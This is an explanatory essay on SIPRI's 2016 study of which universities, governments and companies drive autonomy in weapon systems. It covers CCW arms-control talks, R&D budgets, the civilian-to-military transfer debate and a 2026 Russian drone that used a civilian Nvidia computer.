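# SIPRI's 2016 study of who develops the technology behind autonomous weapons

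## Why SIPRI made the study and how it went about it

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed whether to restrict them since 2013, and some diplomats have worried that a restriction could hold back civilian technology. The software that helps a weapon recognise a target has much in common with the software that helps a driverless car recognise a pedestrian, so a treaty on weapons could, in principle, also slow the development of driverless cars.

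In December 2016 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and arms control from open sources, published a working paper on the factual basis of that worry. In *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, Vincent Boulanin (2016) set out to find which fields of research and which countries produce the relevant technology, and whether it comes from civilian or military laboratories. He reports that several delegations had already voiced concern about innovation, but he does not name them or quote their statements. He wanted to provide an "unbiased baseline" for later discussion of whether a treaty could work and what it would affect, and he says he is not arguing for or against one.

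### The talks in Geneva

The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty through which states prohibit or restrict weapons they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The convention is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons sit in protocols, so a CCW ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), as the convention calls them, would need a new protocol. States can agree on a protocol quickly. In an earlier paper on the talks, *Mapping the debate on LAWS at the CCW* (2016), Boulanin points out that the parties took only two years to agree on a ban on blinding lasers. A blinding laser is a recognisable object, however, while states have no agreed definition of LAWS.

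Three informal meetings of experts in Geneva preceded the SIPRI study. Delegates came from 87 states in May 2014, 90 in April 2015 and 94 in April 2016, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a pre-emptive ban. The 2014 meeting covered ethical, legal, military and technical aspects (UN Geneva, 2014). None of the meetings had a mandate to negotiate. States disagreed about definitions from the start. France and the United States thought it too early to define LAWS, while China held that talks without a clear definition would reach no meaningful conclusion. By April 2016, ten states were ready to present detailed definitions of their own, and at least sixteen affirmed that LAWS did not yet exist.

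The 2016 meeting ended with a recommendation for a formal Group of Governmental Experts. States created the group at the CCW's review conference of 12–16 December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Boulanin's paper appeared that same month. At its first meeting, in November 2017, the group agreed that its work should not hamper civilian research and development, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

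The paper's list of states supporting a ban was already out of date when it was published. Boulanin lists nine, the same nine as in his March 2016 paper. Wareham counts fourteen, because Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua had joined them in April. Fourteen was still a small minority, so Boulanin's larger point that most states had not yet made up their minds still holds.

Boulanin is a political scientist who joined SIPRI in 2014 and now directs its programme on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the project. None of the four countries supported a ban in 2016. At the April meeting the Swiss delegation called a ban premature. The Dutch said that they could not support a moratorium, but they also opposed deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control. Many states and campaigners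 use that phrase for the degree of human judgement over force that they want guaranteed. Boulanin takes sole responsibility for the content, and the paper does not read as if it was written to support its sponsors' positions.

### What autonomy consists of

Boulanin defines autonomy as the ability of a technology to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. Four groups of components make this possible. Sensors gather data. Chips run sensing software, which interprets the data, and control software, which selects an action. Communication links and interfaces connect the machine to people or other machines where the task requires it. Actuators, which are motors and cylinders, drive the parts that act on the surroundings, such as wheels, grippers or weapons. All of these components need a source of power.

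The software can be very simple. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the full report of the SIPRI project, gives the example of a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it falls between two set values. An autonomous vacuum cleaner needs somewhat more sophisticated software, because it may carry a map of the floor to keep track of areas its sensors cannot currently see. More complex systems weigh possible actions against a goal.

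People apply the word "autonomous" both to whole machines and to single functions within them. SIPRI chose to look at functions. In a companion paper, a primer also titled *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2016), Boulanin sorts them into five areas:

- mobility, such as navigation or landing
- health management, such as detecting a fault or a low battery
- interoperability, meaning work with other machines or with people
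- battlefield intelligence
- the use of force

A drone that picks its own targets raises many more legal questions than one that only lands by itself. Boulanin looked at individual functions, so he could study the technology behind both without first deciding which machines count as LAWS.

### Who innovates, and where civilian and military work part

Boulanin divides research and development (R&D) into three stages. Basic research adds to general knowledge through theory or experiment. Applied research looks for methods to solve a concrete problem. Experimental development builds on both to improve a product or make a new one. He considers development the most important stage for regulators to watch because a technology takes its final shape there, but he warns against ignoring research, since major breakthroughs cannot happen without it.

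The work is done in university, government and company laboratories. University laboratories concentrate on research and seldom go beyond the applied stage, even when the armed forces pay. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for instance, lets its researchers accept military money only for basic and applied research. Government laboratories mostly do applied research, some of it on problems ten to fifty years away and some on needs that the state expects within five to ten years. The best-known government agency in the field, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), designs and funds projects but leaves the research to universities and companies. Company laboratories concentrate on development. Boulanin distinguishes civilian firms, which must invest in R&D to keep their customers, from arms makers, which in effect have only the state as a customer and rarely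 develop a weapon without some assurance that it will buy it.

An "innovation ecosystem" consists of these laboratories and the knowledge, people and money that pass between them. Universities supply ideas and trained staff, governments supply funds and research problems, and companies turn results into products and sometimes pay for academic research. Boston Dynamics, for example, began as a spin-off from MIT, founded in 1992 by Marc Raibert, who had led a group there that worked on self-balancing robots with legs. Contracts from the US Department of Defense then led to the company's much-discussed prototypes of two-legged and four-legged robots. Boulanin notes that academics found companies partly because of limits on what universities may do for the military.

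A dual-use technology is one that people can develop and use for both civilian and military purposes. Boulanin's central premise is that, in many fields, there is no fundamental difference between civilian and military research, whether basic or applied. The difference generally emerges in development, when engineers account for the eventual user's requirements. Armed forces tend to want performance, survivability and reliability, while civilian buyers care more about price, ease of use and looks. This premise matters because it implies that a regulator could monitor the making of weapons and leave most of the underlying science alone.

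The evidence for this premise is plausible but old. Boulanin draws mainly on defence economics from the early and middle 1990s, and he notes that most of the literature dates from around the end of the cold war, with relatively few academic studies since. The premise fits his main examples, electronics and computer programming, fairly well, but it fits some of the projects in his survey less well. For example, he classes DARPA's TRACE programme as applied research, yet its purpose is automatic target recognition for surveillance and strike missions, so a military user shaped the work long before any product existed. The premise therefore holds as a tendency, with exceptions in the area that worries opponents of autonomous weapons.

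### How to map something that is not an industry

There is no ready list of organizations that develop autonomy, because it has no settled definition and is neither an academic discipline nor a market sector. Boulanin describes it as a property that very different technologies can have. The components it requires also depend on the task, the mission and the environment, so even two functions of the same weapon may use different technology. He concluded that no single study could cover everything relevant. His own concentrates on software for perception and decision-making and gives little attention to sensors and processors.

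He compared universities by number of publications. Microsoft's academic search index already ranked institutions in five areas of AI, including machine learning and computer vision, and he took the top ten in each for 2011–16. The index had no robotics ranking, so he searched it for three keywords over 2000–16 and listed the twenty institutions that appeared most often for each. Boulanin concedes that such counts measure neither quality nor impact and cover only papers in English. The method is also coarse. A urology institute and the Cleveland Clinic both make the top twenty for "robotics", presumably because surgeons publish on robot-assisted operations, and Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute is listed separately from the university. The rankings can support claims about which countries lead, but they are weak evidence of whether one laboratory is ahead of another.

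He covered governments by searching for public information on military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. Maaike Verbruggen, then a research assistant at SIPRI, helped with the literature and data. Secrecy made this search difficult. American projects fill seven pages of his tables and British projects fill one, but he found nothing substantial for several countries, including China and Israel. The gap is partly due to real differences in effort and partly due to how much information each country puts online, and the two can't be separated using the tables.

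The paper covers companies even less systematically. Boulanin relied on press reports, market research, patent statistics and earlier studies, and he offers general observations about each industry instead of a full survey. He could not establish what the arms makers' own research departments work on. He also thanks experts he interviewed for background but does not name them or say how many there were, so readers cannot tell which statements rest on their interviews.

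The last source is a sample of companies that make autonomous weapons, from a dataset that SIPRI was compiling. Boulanin needed a firm criterion for this list, so he used the definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* defines them as weapons "capable of independently selecting and attacking targets without human intervention". This broad definition covers the Phalanx short-range air defence gun, sentry robots, certain torpedoes, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. By this definition, dozens of autonomous weapons were already on the market in 2016. Sixteen governments declared that year that LAWS did not exist, which is compatible with the ICRC definition because many governments used the name LAWS only for more capable machines that nobody had yet built.

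Boulanin sorted the results by science (the research fields that drive autonomy), geography (the countries where the leading institutions are) and sector (whether civilian or military work leads). The sector results bear most directly on the delegates' fear, because a treaty could seriously harm civilian innovation only if civilian laboratories do much of the relevant work.

### The paper and the report that absorbed it

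SIPRI launched the wider project in February 2016. That April, Boulanin presented it to CCW delegates in Geneva, at a session on "mapping autonomy", to give them what he called a "reality check". The session's programme, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2016), covered civilian as well as military developments. SIPRI planned four working papers. The primer, which also came out in December 2016, explains the technology, and the study of innovation is the second in the series. The other two were to cover the capabilities of existing weapons and the political forces for and against autonomy.

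The final report, due in early 2017, appeared that November under the names of Boulanin and Verbruggen. It draws on a dataset of 381 military systems, and its fifth chapter revises the text of the 2016 paper. Boulanin and Verbruggen added control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state, as a third discipline behind autonomy, alongside AI and robotics. They also shortened the robotics ranking from twenty institutions to fifteen. The 2017 version better reflects Boulanin's later views, but readers still need the 2016 paper for the projects themselves, because its agency-by-agency tables of military research have no equivalent in the 2017 report's appendix.

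## Which universities, governments and companies the study found

### Universities

US institutions hold 73 of the 110 places in Boulanin's eight publication rankings, of which five cover AI and three cover robotics. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford appear in all eight, and the University of California, Berkeley in six. The rankings also include companies. Microsoft comes first in four of the five AI rankings, and IBM and Google also appear. Boulanin concludes that US universities largely dominate every topic, and that the most productive universities elsewhere are in Western Europe, South Korea and China.

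South Korea does not belong in that sentence. It has only two of the 110 places, and one of those is Nanyang Technological University, which Boulanin lists under South Korea but which is in Singapore. The other is Yonsei University, which comes twentieth and last for "robotics". Boulanin and Verbruggen shortened the robotics lists in 2017, and Yonsei dropped out, but they kept the claim about South Korea. The only university left to support it was the one in Singapore. Japan and Canada have three places each, but the claim does not include them.

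The study also wrongly lists the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne under France and the Vattikuti Urology Institute, which is in Detroit, under Finland. Arbor Networks and Deutsche Telekom rank eighteenth and nineteenth for "autonomous systems", probably because network engineers use that term for a part of the internet with a single routing policy.

The US still leads. Its institutions hold 39 of the 60 places on the robotics lists, or 65%. Without the two network companies, the two medical institutions and the three separate entries for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, the US share is 34 of 53, or 64%. Europe is still second, with 24 places across all eight lists. The case for China is weaker. It has three places, all for AI, though a count of papers in English probably understates Chinese work.

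The rankings also leave out subjects that matter a great deal for weapons. Boulanin names eleven areas of basic research that AI and robotics share, including planning, manipulation, collective work by groups of machines, and verification, which means ensuring that a system meets its requirements and has no unwanted behaviours. He notes that far fewer scholars work on verification than on computer vision. None of the eight lists covers verification, so the tables cannot show which country is best at checking autonomous systems.

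### Governments

The table below gives Boulanin's figures for the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. The R&D figures are for 2014, in constant 2010 dollars. A dash means he had no data.

| Country | Share of sales by the top 100 arms companies (%) | Military R&D ($ billion) | Military share of government R&D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.4 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| United Kingdom | 10.4 | 2.3 | 16.9 |
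| Russia | 10.2 | – | – |
| France | 5.6 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Italy | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Japan | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Israel | 1.9 | – | – |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Germany | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| India | 1.2 | – | – |
| China | – | – | – |

The United States spent $64.4 billion on military R&D of all kinds. The six other countries with data, all American allies, spent $8.9 billion between them, about a seventh as much. The table has no figures for China, Russia, Israel or India, so it doesn't show how US spending compares with that of its rivals. The missing figure for China matters most, since SIPRI estimated China's total military spending at $215 billion, more than three times Russia's.

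Boulanin also listed the individual research projects he could find. DARPA alone has 29 entries, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory 13, Russia seven, Japan six and India four. He sorted the projects into five categories:

- Generic AI. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence project tries to build machine-learning models that can explain their decisions to users.
- Battlefield intelligence. The US Office of Naval Research has a project to recognise objects and activities in surveillance imagery and infer threats from them.
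- Human–machine communication. The US Marine Corps is working on robots that obey hand and arm signals when radio is limited.
- Command and control, and collaborative autonomy. The main example is DARPA's CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment.
- Autonomy in unmanned systems. The Office of Naval Research wants swarms of cheap drones that can overwhelm an enemy's defences.

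CODE comes close to the weapons that worry campaigners. DARPA wanted a group of drones to work together under one person in a denied environment, where an enemy can, for instance, jam radio links. The drones would keep assessing their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions to this supervisor, who would approve or reject each one and could change the mission. They would find targets and engage them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement". They would also draw on nearby drones with the same software and adapt to losses in the group and unexpected threats. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the aim more bluntly, as a coordinated attack under one person's supervisory control.

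DARPA's description does not make clear whether the supervisor would approve each attack or only the group's general plan. If the supervisor approved only the plan, the drones would select and attack targets themselves, and CODE would meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. It is also unclear how the supervisor would approve anything once jamming had cut the link.

Boulanin found no project explicitly aimed at developing LAWS, though he thinks several could supply building blocks. He uses LAWS narrowly here, to mean weapons that can carry out an offensive mission in complete autonomy, without even a human supervisor, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. His list of DARPA projects includes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA intended to find its target independently, without precise prior intelligence. He also lists the missile among autonomous weapons, so by the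 broader Red Cross definition at least one government project openly aimed to develop one.

Boulanin found no substantial information about relevant projects in China, France, Israel, Italy or South Korea. He also has no table for Germany, although he does not list it among the gaps. A year later, Boulanin and Verbruggen filled in some of the missing information, mostly with plans rather than budgets. China had made AI and robotics priorities in 2014, and under its policy of "civil–military fusion" the armed forces, universities and industry develop technology jointly. France's defence minister announced in February 2017 that AI would play a growing part in new military technology. They still found nothing on Italy's military research in AI and robotics.

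The sums SIPRI did find for military autonomy outside the United States were small. The British laboratory had spent at least £16 million on such projects since 2010, and Japan set aside 900 million yen ($7.8 million) in its 2017 budget for research into autonomous surveillance by underwater vehicles.

### The American budget for autonomy

The United States was the only country with an official figure for military R&D on autonomy: $149 million in fiscal year 2015. The figure covers applied research and "advanced technology development", the Pentagon's term for experimental development. Boulanin and Verbruggen break it down by priority:

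| Priority | 2015 funding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Interaction and collaboration between humans and autonomous systems | 73 |
| Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence | 51 |
| Teams of autonomous systems | 13 |
| Testing and evaluation | 9 |
| General | 3 |

DARPA received 29% of the money, the Office of Naval Research 25%, the Army Research Laboratory 13% and the Air Force Research Laboratory 5%. The remaining 28% went directly to universities and companies. Almost half of the budget was for getting people and machines to work together, so the programme does not appear intended to remove people from the process. Only 6% was for testing, although new test procedures for adaptive systems were one of the Pentagon's four stated priorities.

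Boulanin and Verbruggen add that the Pentagon had earmarked $18 billion for autonomy for 2016–20. That is $3.6 billion a year, about 24 times the 2015 figure, and they do not comment on the jump. The most likely explanation is that the $18 billion covered much more than autonomy. Defense News (2016) reported that the Pentagon planned to spend the same sum over five years on its "third offset" strategy, which The Diplomat (2016) describes as an effort to stay militarily superior to competitors such as China and Russia.

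Only $3 billion of the $18 billion was for human–machine collaboration and teaming. Undersea warfare and countering enemy efforts to keep US forces out of a region got $3 billion each, cyber and electronic warfare got $1.7 billion, and guided munitions and wargaming got $500 million each. The rest, more than $6 billion, was for classified capabilities, according to Inside Defense. Some of that money may have gone to autonomy too, so the total for autonomy could be more than $3 billion.

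The total spent on the strategy depends on how it is defined. Katherine Blakeley of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told Federal News Network that the strategy's core was human–machine teaming, learning systems, semi-autonomous weapons and assisted human operations. Those areas made up about $1 billion of a defence budget of nearly $600 billion.

The United States was spending $149 million, $600 million, $1 billion or $3.6 billion a year, depending on what one counts. The lowest figure is the best one to compare with other countries' research budgets, and the highest should not be used as a measure of spending on autonomy at all. A later budget total that included drone purchases would seem to show an enormous rise over 2015, even if research spending had stayed flat.

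### What six industries contribute

Boulanin looked at six industries. Makers of factory robots are the largest part of the robotics industry, but they have had little interest in autonomy because their machines repeat programmed movements in controlled surroundings. The relevant work is on service robots, which assist people, often in changing conditions, and so need more autonomy.

Aerospace companies contributed technology for automated flight. Large drones can take off and land by themselves partly because of research on airliners, whose makers wanted planes that were safer and cheaper to run. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Israel Aerospace Industries also build many of the larger drones. Most of these drones still need a human operator for the main part of a mission. Boulanin attributes this partly to resistance in the armed forces, since longer autonomous flights were already technically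 possible.

More than thirty companies were developing self-driving vehicles in 2016. Some funded basic research at universities, including Toyota, which put $50 million into work at Stanford and MIT. The companies' engineers were trying to make computers recognise what pedestrians are doing, a problem that also arises in military surveillance and targeting. Mass production of driverless cars could also make sensors and chips cheaper for large military robots.

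The information technology industry had already made parts for smaller machines cheaper. Smartphones brought down the price of batteries, chips, cameras and motion sensors, and Microsoft's Kinect, a video game sensor, gave robot builders a cheap way to let their machines scan their surroundings in three dimensions. Internet companies also write software that analyses pictures and videos, and Boulanin sees little difference between this software and what armed forces want for sorting through drone footage.

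Surveillance companies such as Sagem specialise in developing systems that identify people from photographs or video without their cooperation. The companies sell these systems to police forces, intelligence agencies and private security firms, but armed forces could also use them to identify individual targets.

The arms industry's own innovations came from demand for automatic defences, such as the Goalkeeper gun that protects ships, and for missiles that recognise a target by matching it to a stored signature. By 2016 the industry's most visible work was on unmanned vehicles and drones. BAE Systems, for example, was leading work on Taranis, a stealth drone meant to operate where an enemy blocks communications.

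### Who makes autonomous weapons

Boulanin's sample of weapon makers includes those that make air defence systems, such as the American Patriot and Phalanx, and active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, which protect a single vehicle from incoming rockets. It also includes makers of sentry weapons, such as Samsung's SGR-A1, and of a large group of munitions: missiles, shells that sense their targets, torpedoes, mines that release a torpedo, and loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy.

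The sample is too inclusive in places. It contains Boeing's Small Diameter Bomb, which does not select its target but flies to coordinates chosen by a person. Boulanin and Verbruggen later classed it as a munition with an assigned target location. The problem is greater for loitering munitions. Boulanin names eleven makers, from the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and Europe, but a year later he and Verbruggen knew of only four operational models that could work in a fully autonomous mode, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K.

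Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries that had deployed or were developing weapons able to find and engage targets autonomously. Most of these weapons were for defence. Human supervisors oversee them, and they are meant to fire by themselves only when people could not react in time.

### How well the geographical finding holds

Boulanin concludes that the United States leads innovation in the fields that matter most for autonomy in weapons, and that the other important institutions are mainly in Western Europe and East Asia. He bases this on publications, research budgets, military projects and the location of leading companies. The publications support his conclusion, but the budgets and projects are weaker evidence because the United States discloses much more than other countries. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen made the claim more carefully, crediting the United States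 with the "most visible, articulated and perhaps successful" military R&D on autonomy.

Countries rank differently by patents than by publications. Boulanin cites World Intellectual Property Organization figures for robotics patents between 2005 and 2011, in which Japan comes first, followed by China, South Korea, the United States and Germany. These figures are better evidence of South Korea's importance than anything in the publication rankings. They also suggest that the American lead is in software rather than in robotics as a whole. They do not refute that lead, because the Chinese and German patents mainly concern industrial robots, which need little autonomy.

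The finding also leaves out Israel, which is in neither Western Europe nor East Asia and has no institution in the rankings. Yet Israel made every operational loitering munition known to be capable of full autonomy. The publication rankings are therefore a poor guide to where autonomous weapons will come from, since a leading producer may not be among the leading publishers of research.

Turkey and Ukraine were marginal in Boulanin's 2016 sample, which has one company from each, Roketsan with a cruise missile and Microtek with active protection systems. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) surveyed fifty arms producers for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sixteen were American, four Chinese and four Israeli. The Turkish entry was STM, a state-owned company that was adding facial recognition to its Kargu loitering munition. STM advertised that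 the Kargu could attack autonomously once someone had entered the target's coordinates, so a person still chooses the location. Facial recognition would matter more because it could let the weapon choose whom to attack.

Slijper's survey includes companies from Australia, Estonia, Singapore and Taiwan, none of which are in Boulanin's sample. He sees a big increase over ten years in the number of countries and companies working on these technologies. Comparing the two lists cannot measure that increase, because Slijper chose companies for their size or relevance to *increasingly* autonomous weapons, and so included makers of unarmed vehicles. His survey has no Ukrainian company, and both lists predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so neither is a guide to what Ukraine produces now.

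The publication rankings would be the easiest part of the study to update, but nobody can repeat them exactly because Microsoft closed the academic search service they used at the end of 2021. A new count could be compared with Boulanin's if it covered the same topics and measured each country's share of the leading institutions. A count of all papers by country would not be comparable, since a country can publish many papers without having an institution near the top.

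## How far the civilian lead carries over into weapons

Boulanin treats civilian companies' lead in autonomy innovation as established. He gives most weight to internet companies such as Google, Amazon and Baidu, and to carmakers such as Toyota that have moved into self-driving cars. Whether their lead matters for weapons depends on how much work it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, and researchers disagree about that.

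### Why arms makers spend less on research

Arms makers take a risk when they develop something on their own initiative, because they depend on the state for orders and it usually pays most of their development costs. G-Nius, an Israeli firm that Boulanin counts among the leading developers of military self-driving vehicles, closed in April 2016 because too few armed forces were interested. iRobot, the American maker of robot vacuum cleaners, gave up its military business after demand from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan declined.

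Boulanin illustrates the difference with figures from a 2014 article by William Lynn, a former US deputy defence secretary. Five of the largest American arms contractors had a combined R&D budget of about $4 billion, less than half of what either Microsoft or Toyota spent in a year. Google had about $60 billion in cash, enough to buy any of the big contractors outright.

These figures show that civilian companies have more money, but not that they spend it on anything a weapon could use. Much of Toyota's research has nothing to do with autonomy. The comparison also leaves out the arms makers' customer, the US government. Its $64.4 billion for military R&D in 2014 was about sixteen times the five contractors' budgets, and some of that money went to the contractors.

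The movement of researchers is better evidence. By 2016 the best-known machine learning scholars reportedly worked mainly for private companies, which had hired them away from universities. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the American defence research organisation CNA, finds a similar shift in funding. The Defense Department funded most of the technology behind the first two American "offset" strategies, which produced long-range missiles in the 1950s and stealth aircraft and precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The technology for the third offset comes almost entirely from the commercial sector.

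Arms makers built the autonomous weapons on the market in 2016, most of which relied on signature matching that was already more than a decade old. The civilian lead was in software that learns from examples and copes with unfamiliar scenes. Older weapons do not use such software.

### Three views of the transfer

Boulanin thinks the civilian lead carries over to weapons only in part. Civilian robots are highly autonomous largely because their designers can simplify the problem. A house or a factory is enclosed, fairly orderly and free of enemies, and engineers can map it in advance so that the robot has less to recognise and fewer decisions to make. A military robot must handle unfamiliar ground and opponents who try to deceive it, attack it or interfere with its autonomy. Armed forces could adopt some civilian technology off the shelf, but Boulanin expects most of it to need substantial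 modification, and he considers arms makers crucial because they do that work.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer expected a much shorter path from civilian technology to weapons. They argued that "spin-in", the military's adoption of civilian technology, had made autonomous weapons "a possibility for the very near future". They define autonomous weapons more narrowly than the Red Cross does, as machines that can operate for long periods in open surroundings and attack many kinds of target. This excludes defensive guns that repeat set actions against incoming missiles.

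Altmann and Sauer base their case on a comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs ores, centrifuges and a huge effort by the state, while the parts of an autonomous weapon are on general sale. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that gives a self-driving car an all-round view, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Once a country has the sensors and the airframe, autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal. They say that engineers could already make a remotely controlled combat drone fire by itself whenever it recognised a simple pattern. They conclude that any country developing armed drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military use, and the number of such countries had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

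Both men belong to a committee of academics that campaigns for robot arms control, and fast, cheap proliferation is central to their case for a ban. They concede that sophisticated autonomous weapons will have to meet the same standards as tanks and combat aircraft. The weapons they expect to spread rapidly are cruder ones, built by states that care less about reliability or the laws of war.

Maaike Verbruggen, who had worked on the SIPRI study, came to doubt that the transfer was easy. In *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, Verbruggen (2019) notes that some people argue the strength of civilian innovation makes a ban urgent, while others argue it makes a ban impractical. Both groups assume that armed forces can readily acquire and use civilian technology, but research on technology transfer suggests otherwise.

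Some obstacles arise before any engineering starts. Civilian and defence companies do business in different ways, their staff seldom know each other, and many civilian engineers do not want to work for the military. Government orders are often too small to justify a civilian company learning the procurement rules. Ilachinski adds that the Pentagon buys far more slowly than commercial technology changes. The armed forces must then modify what they get to meet military standards and develop for themselves whatever has no civilian use. Verbruggen concludes that civilian innovation extends what is technically possible but does not automatically lead to major advances in autonomous weapons or to their rapid spread.

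The social obstacles are lower in some countries, such as Israel, where about 90% of technology workers are veterans because of conscription. They know what soldiers need and often know soldiers personally. This may help explain Israel's lead in loitering munitions.

In all three positions, armed forces have to adapt civilian technology. The positions differ on how much work that takes, which depends on the weapon. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts autonomous weapons into three categories: the "minimum viable product", which is just good enough to use, "military off the shelf" and "boutique". Altmann and Sauer are most persuasive about the first category, while Boulanin's argument about battlefield conditions applies best to the other two.

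### Phones, image analysis and cars

The cheap parts in smartphones support Altmann and Sauer's argument. Those parts made hobby drones possible and needed little change, because a motion sensor does the same job in a phone as in an aircraft.

Microsoft's Kinect is a less straightforward example. It greatly helped robotics research because earlier scanners were either expensive or unreliable. But Microsoft designed it for living rooms, and bright sunshine drowns out the pattern of infrared light it projects to sense its surroundings. The Kinect made it cheaper to learn how to build robots that can see, though a robot for outdoor use still needed a different sensor.

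The image analysis that armed forces wanted in 2016 takes the least adaptation. At the time, people had to watch all the video that surveillance drones recorded. Software that picked out the interesting moments would reduce the staff needed, and running it on the drone would also reduce the amount of video to transmit. The internet companies' software needs new training data for military use, because aerial video of vehicles looks different from holiday photographs. But a person still checks the results, and the software doesn't have to steer anything. A mistake is much less serious than it would be if the software also controlled a weapon.

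Even here, Verbruggen's social obstacles arose. Google supplied software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, but thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. The technology suited the task well and Google's managers were willing to provide it, so the obstacle was the engineers' opposition. This did not hold the Pentagon back for long, because other contractors carried on with Maven.

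Boulanin's best example is self-driving cars. When he wrote, Tesla expected them to be widely on sale in 2018, and Ford and Toyota in 2020. All three were too optimistic. In 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis, but only in selected cities that it has mapped in detail beforehand. Boulanin had noted how much such cars relied on preparation. According to a 2015 Pentagon assessment, Google's car could not recognise a traffic light signal by itself. Computer vision at the time could make out only basic pedestrian behaviour, such as walking, running or looking away.

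A driverless car also depends on other people behaving predictably. Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that the car estimates what other drivers will probably do, and autonomous systems work best when they have an accurate model of their surroundings and little uncertainty. An enemy will try to create uncertainty, so Boulanin sees limited military value in commercial self-driving vehicles, even for carrying supplies, and expects arms makers to design their own.

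Weapons can be easier to build than the comparison with cars suggests. A driverless taxi has to complete millions of journeys without hurting anyone, while a small attack drone makes one journey, mostly through empty air, and its owner expects to lose it. Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomous weapons had advanced furthest in the air and under water, where there are fewer obstacles. The slow progress of driverless cars is good evidence about military trucks and ground robots, but weak evidence about how soon cheap drones could choose their own targets.

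### A civilian computer in a Russian drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains how Ukrainian specialists think the drone worked. An operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and it navigated by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. As it approached, it was to choose its final target itself, using software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

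Wreckage from a Molniya drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and computer vision. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The module is a civilian product that costs several hundred dollars. Nvidia says that it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and the company cannot track each device.

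Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage they showed reporters came from two other drones in the attack. But the evidence goes beyond a company's marketing claims. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. That alone would not prove that they chose their own targets, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The software is stronger evidence. The modules were unencrypted, and investigators say the code listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

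The case supports Altmann and Sauer on the hardware. Despite Western export restrictions, Russia put a commercial computer into a cheap, mass-produced drone. Russia still had military work to do, because civilian products do not include images of Zaporizhzhia or training in how to attack propane tanks. That work evidently did not require a product as refined as a combat aircraft.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone also failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The failure fits Boulanin's earlier warning that autonomous machines struggle in cluttered surroundings, but it did not stop Russia from using the drone. The work needed to turn a component into a usable weapon therefore depends partly on what the user will tolerate. An army that accepts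 misses and civilian deaths can skip much of the engineering that Boulanin considers necessary.

The timing fits Verbruggen's view better than Altmann and Sauer's. Nearly nine years after Altmann and Sauer wrote of the very near future, full autonomy in these drones was still experimental. Ukraine says Russia had been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine was running its own tests in occupied Crimea. Until then, Meduza reports, the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target its operator has already chosen. Both armies had strong reasons to go further and cheap computers to do it with, so the delay suggests that the technology was harder to adapt than to buy.

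Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports that specialists found a Jetson Orin, a civilian computer module, in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile launched from aircraft. The module was made in March 2025, according to The Insider. Ukrainian intelligence says only that the find "may indicate" the use of AI, and the caution is sensible, because the same computer could process images for navigation without selecting targets. The find does show that a civilian computer can be used in a large weapon as well as a small one. But the computer is a small part of the work, and a state still needs an arms industry, as Boulanin says, to build the airframe, engine and warhead and make them function together.

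### Investors and refusals

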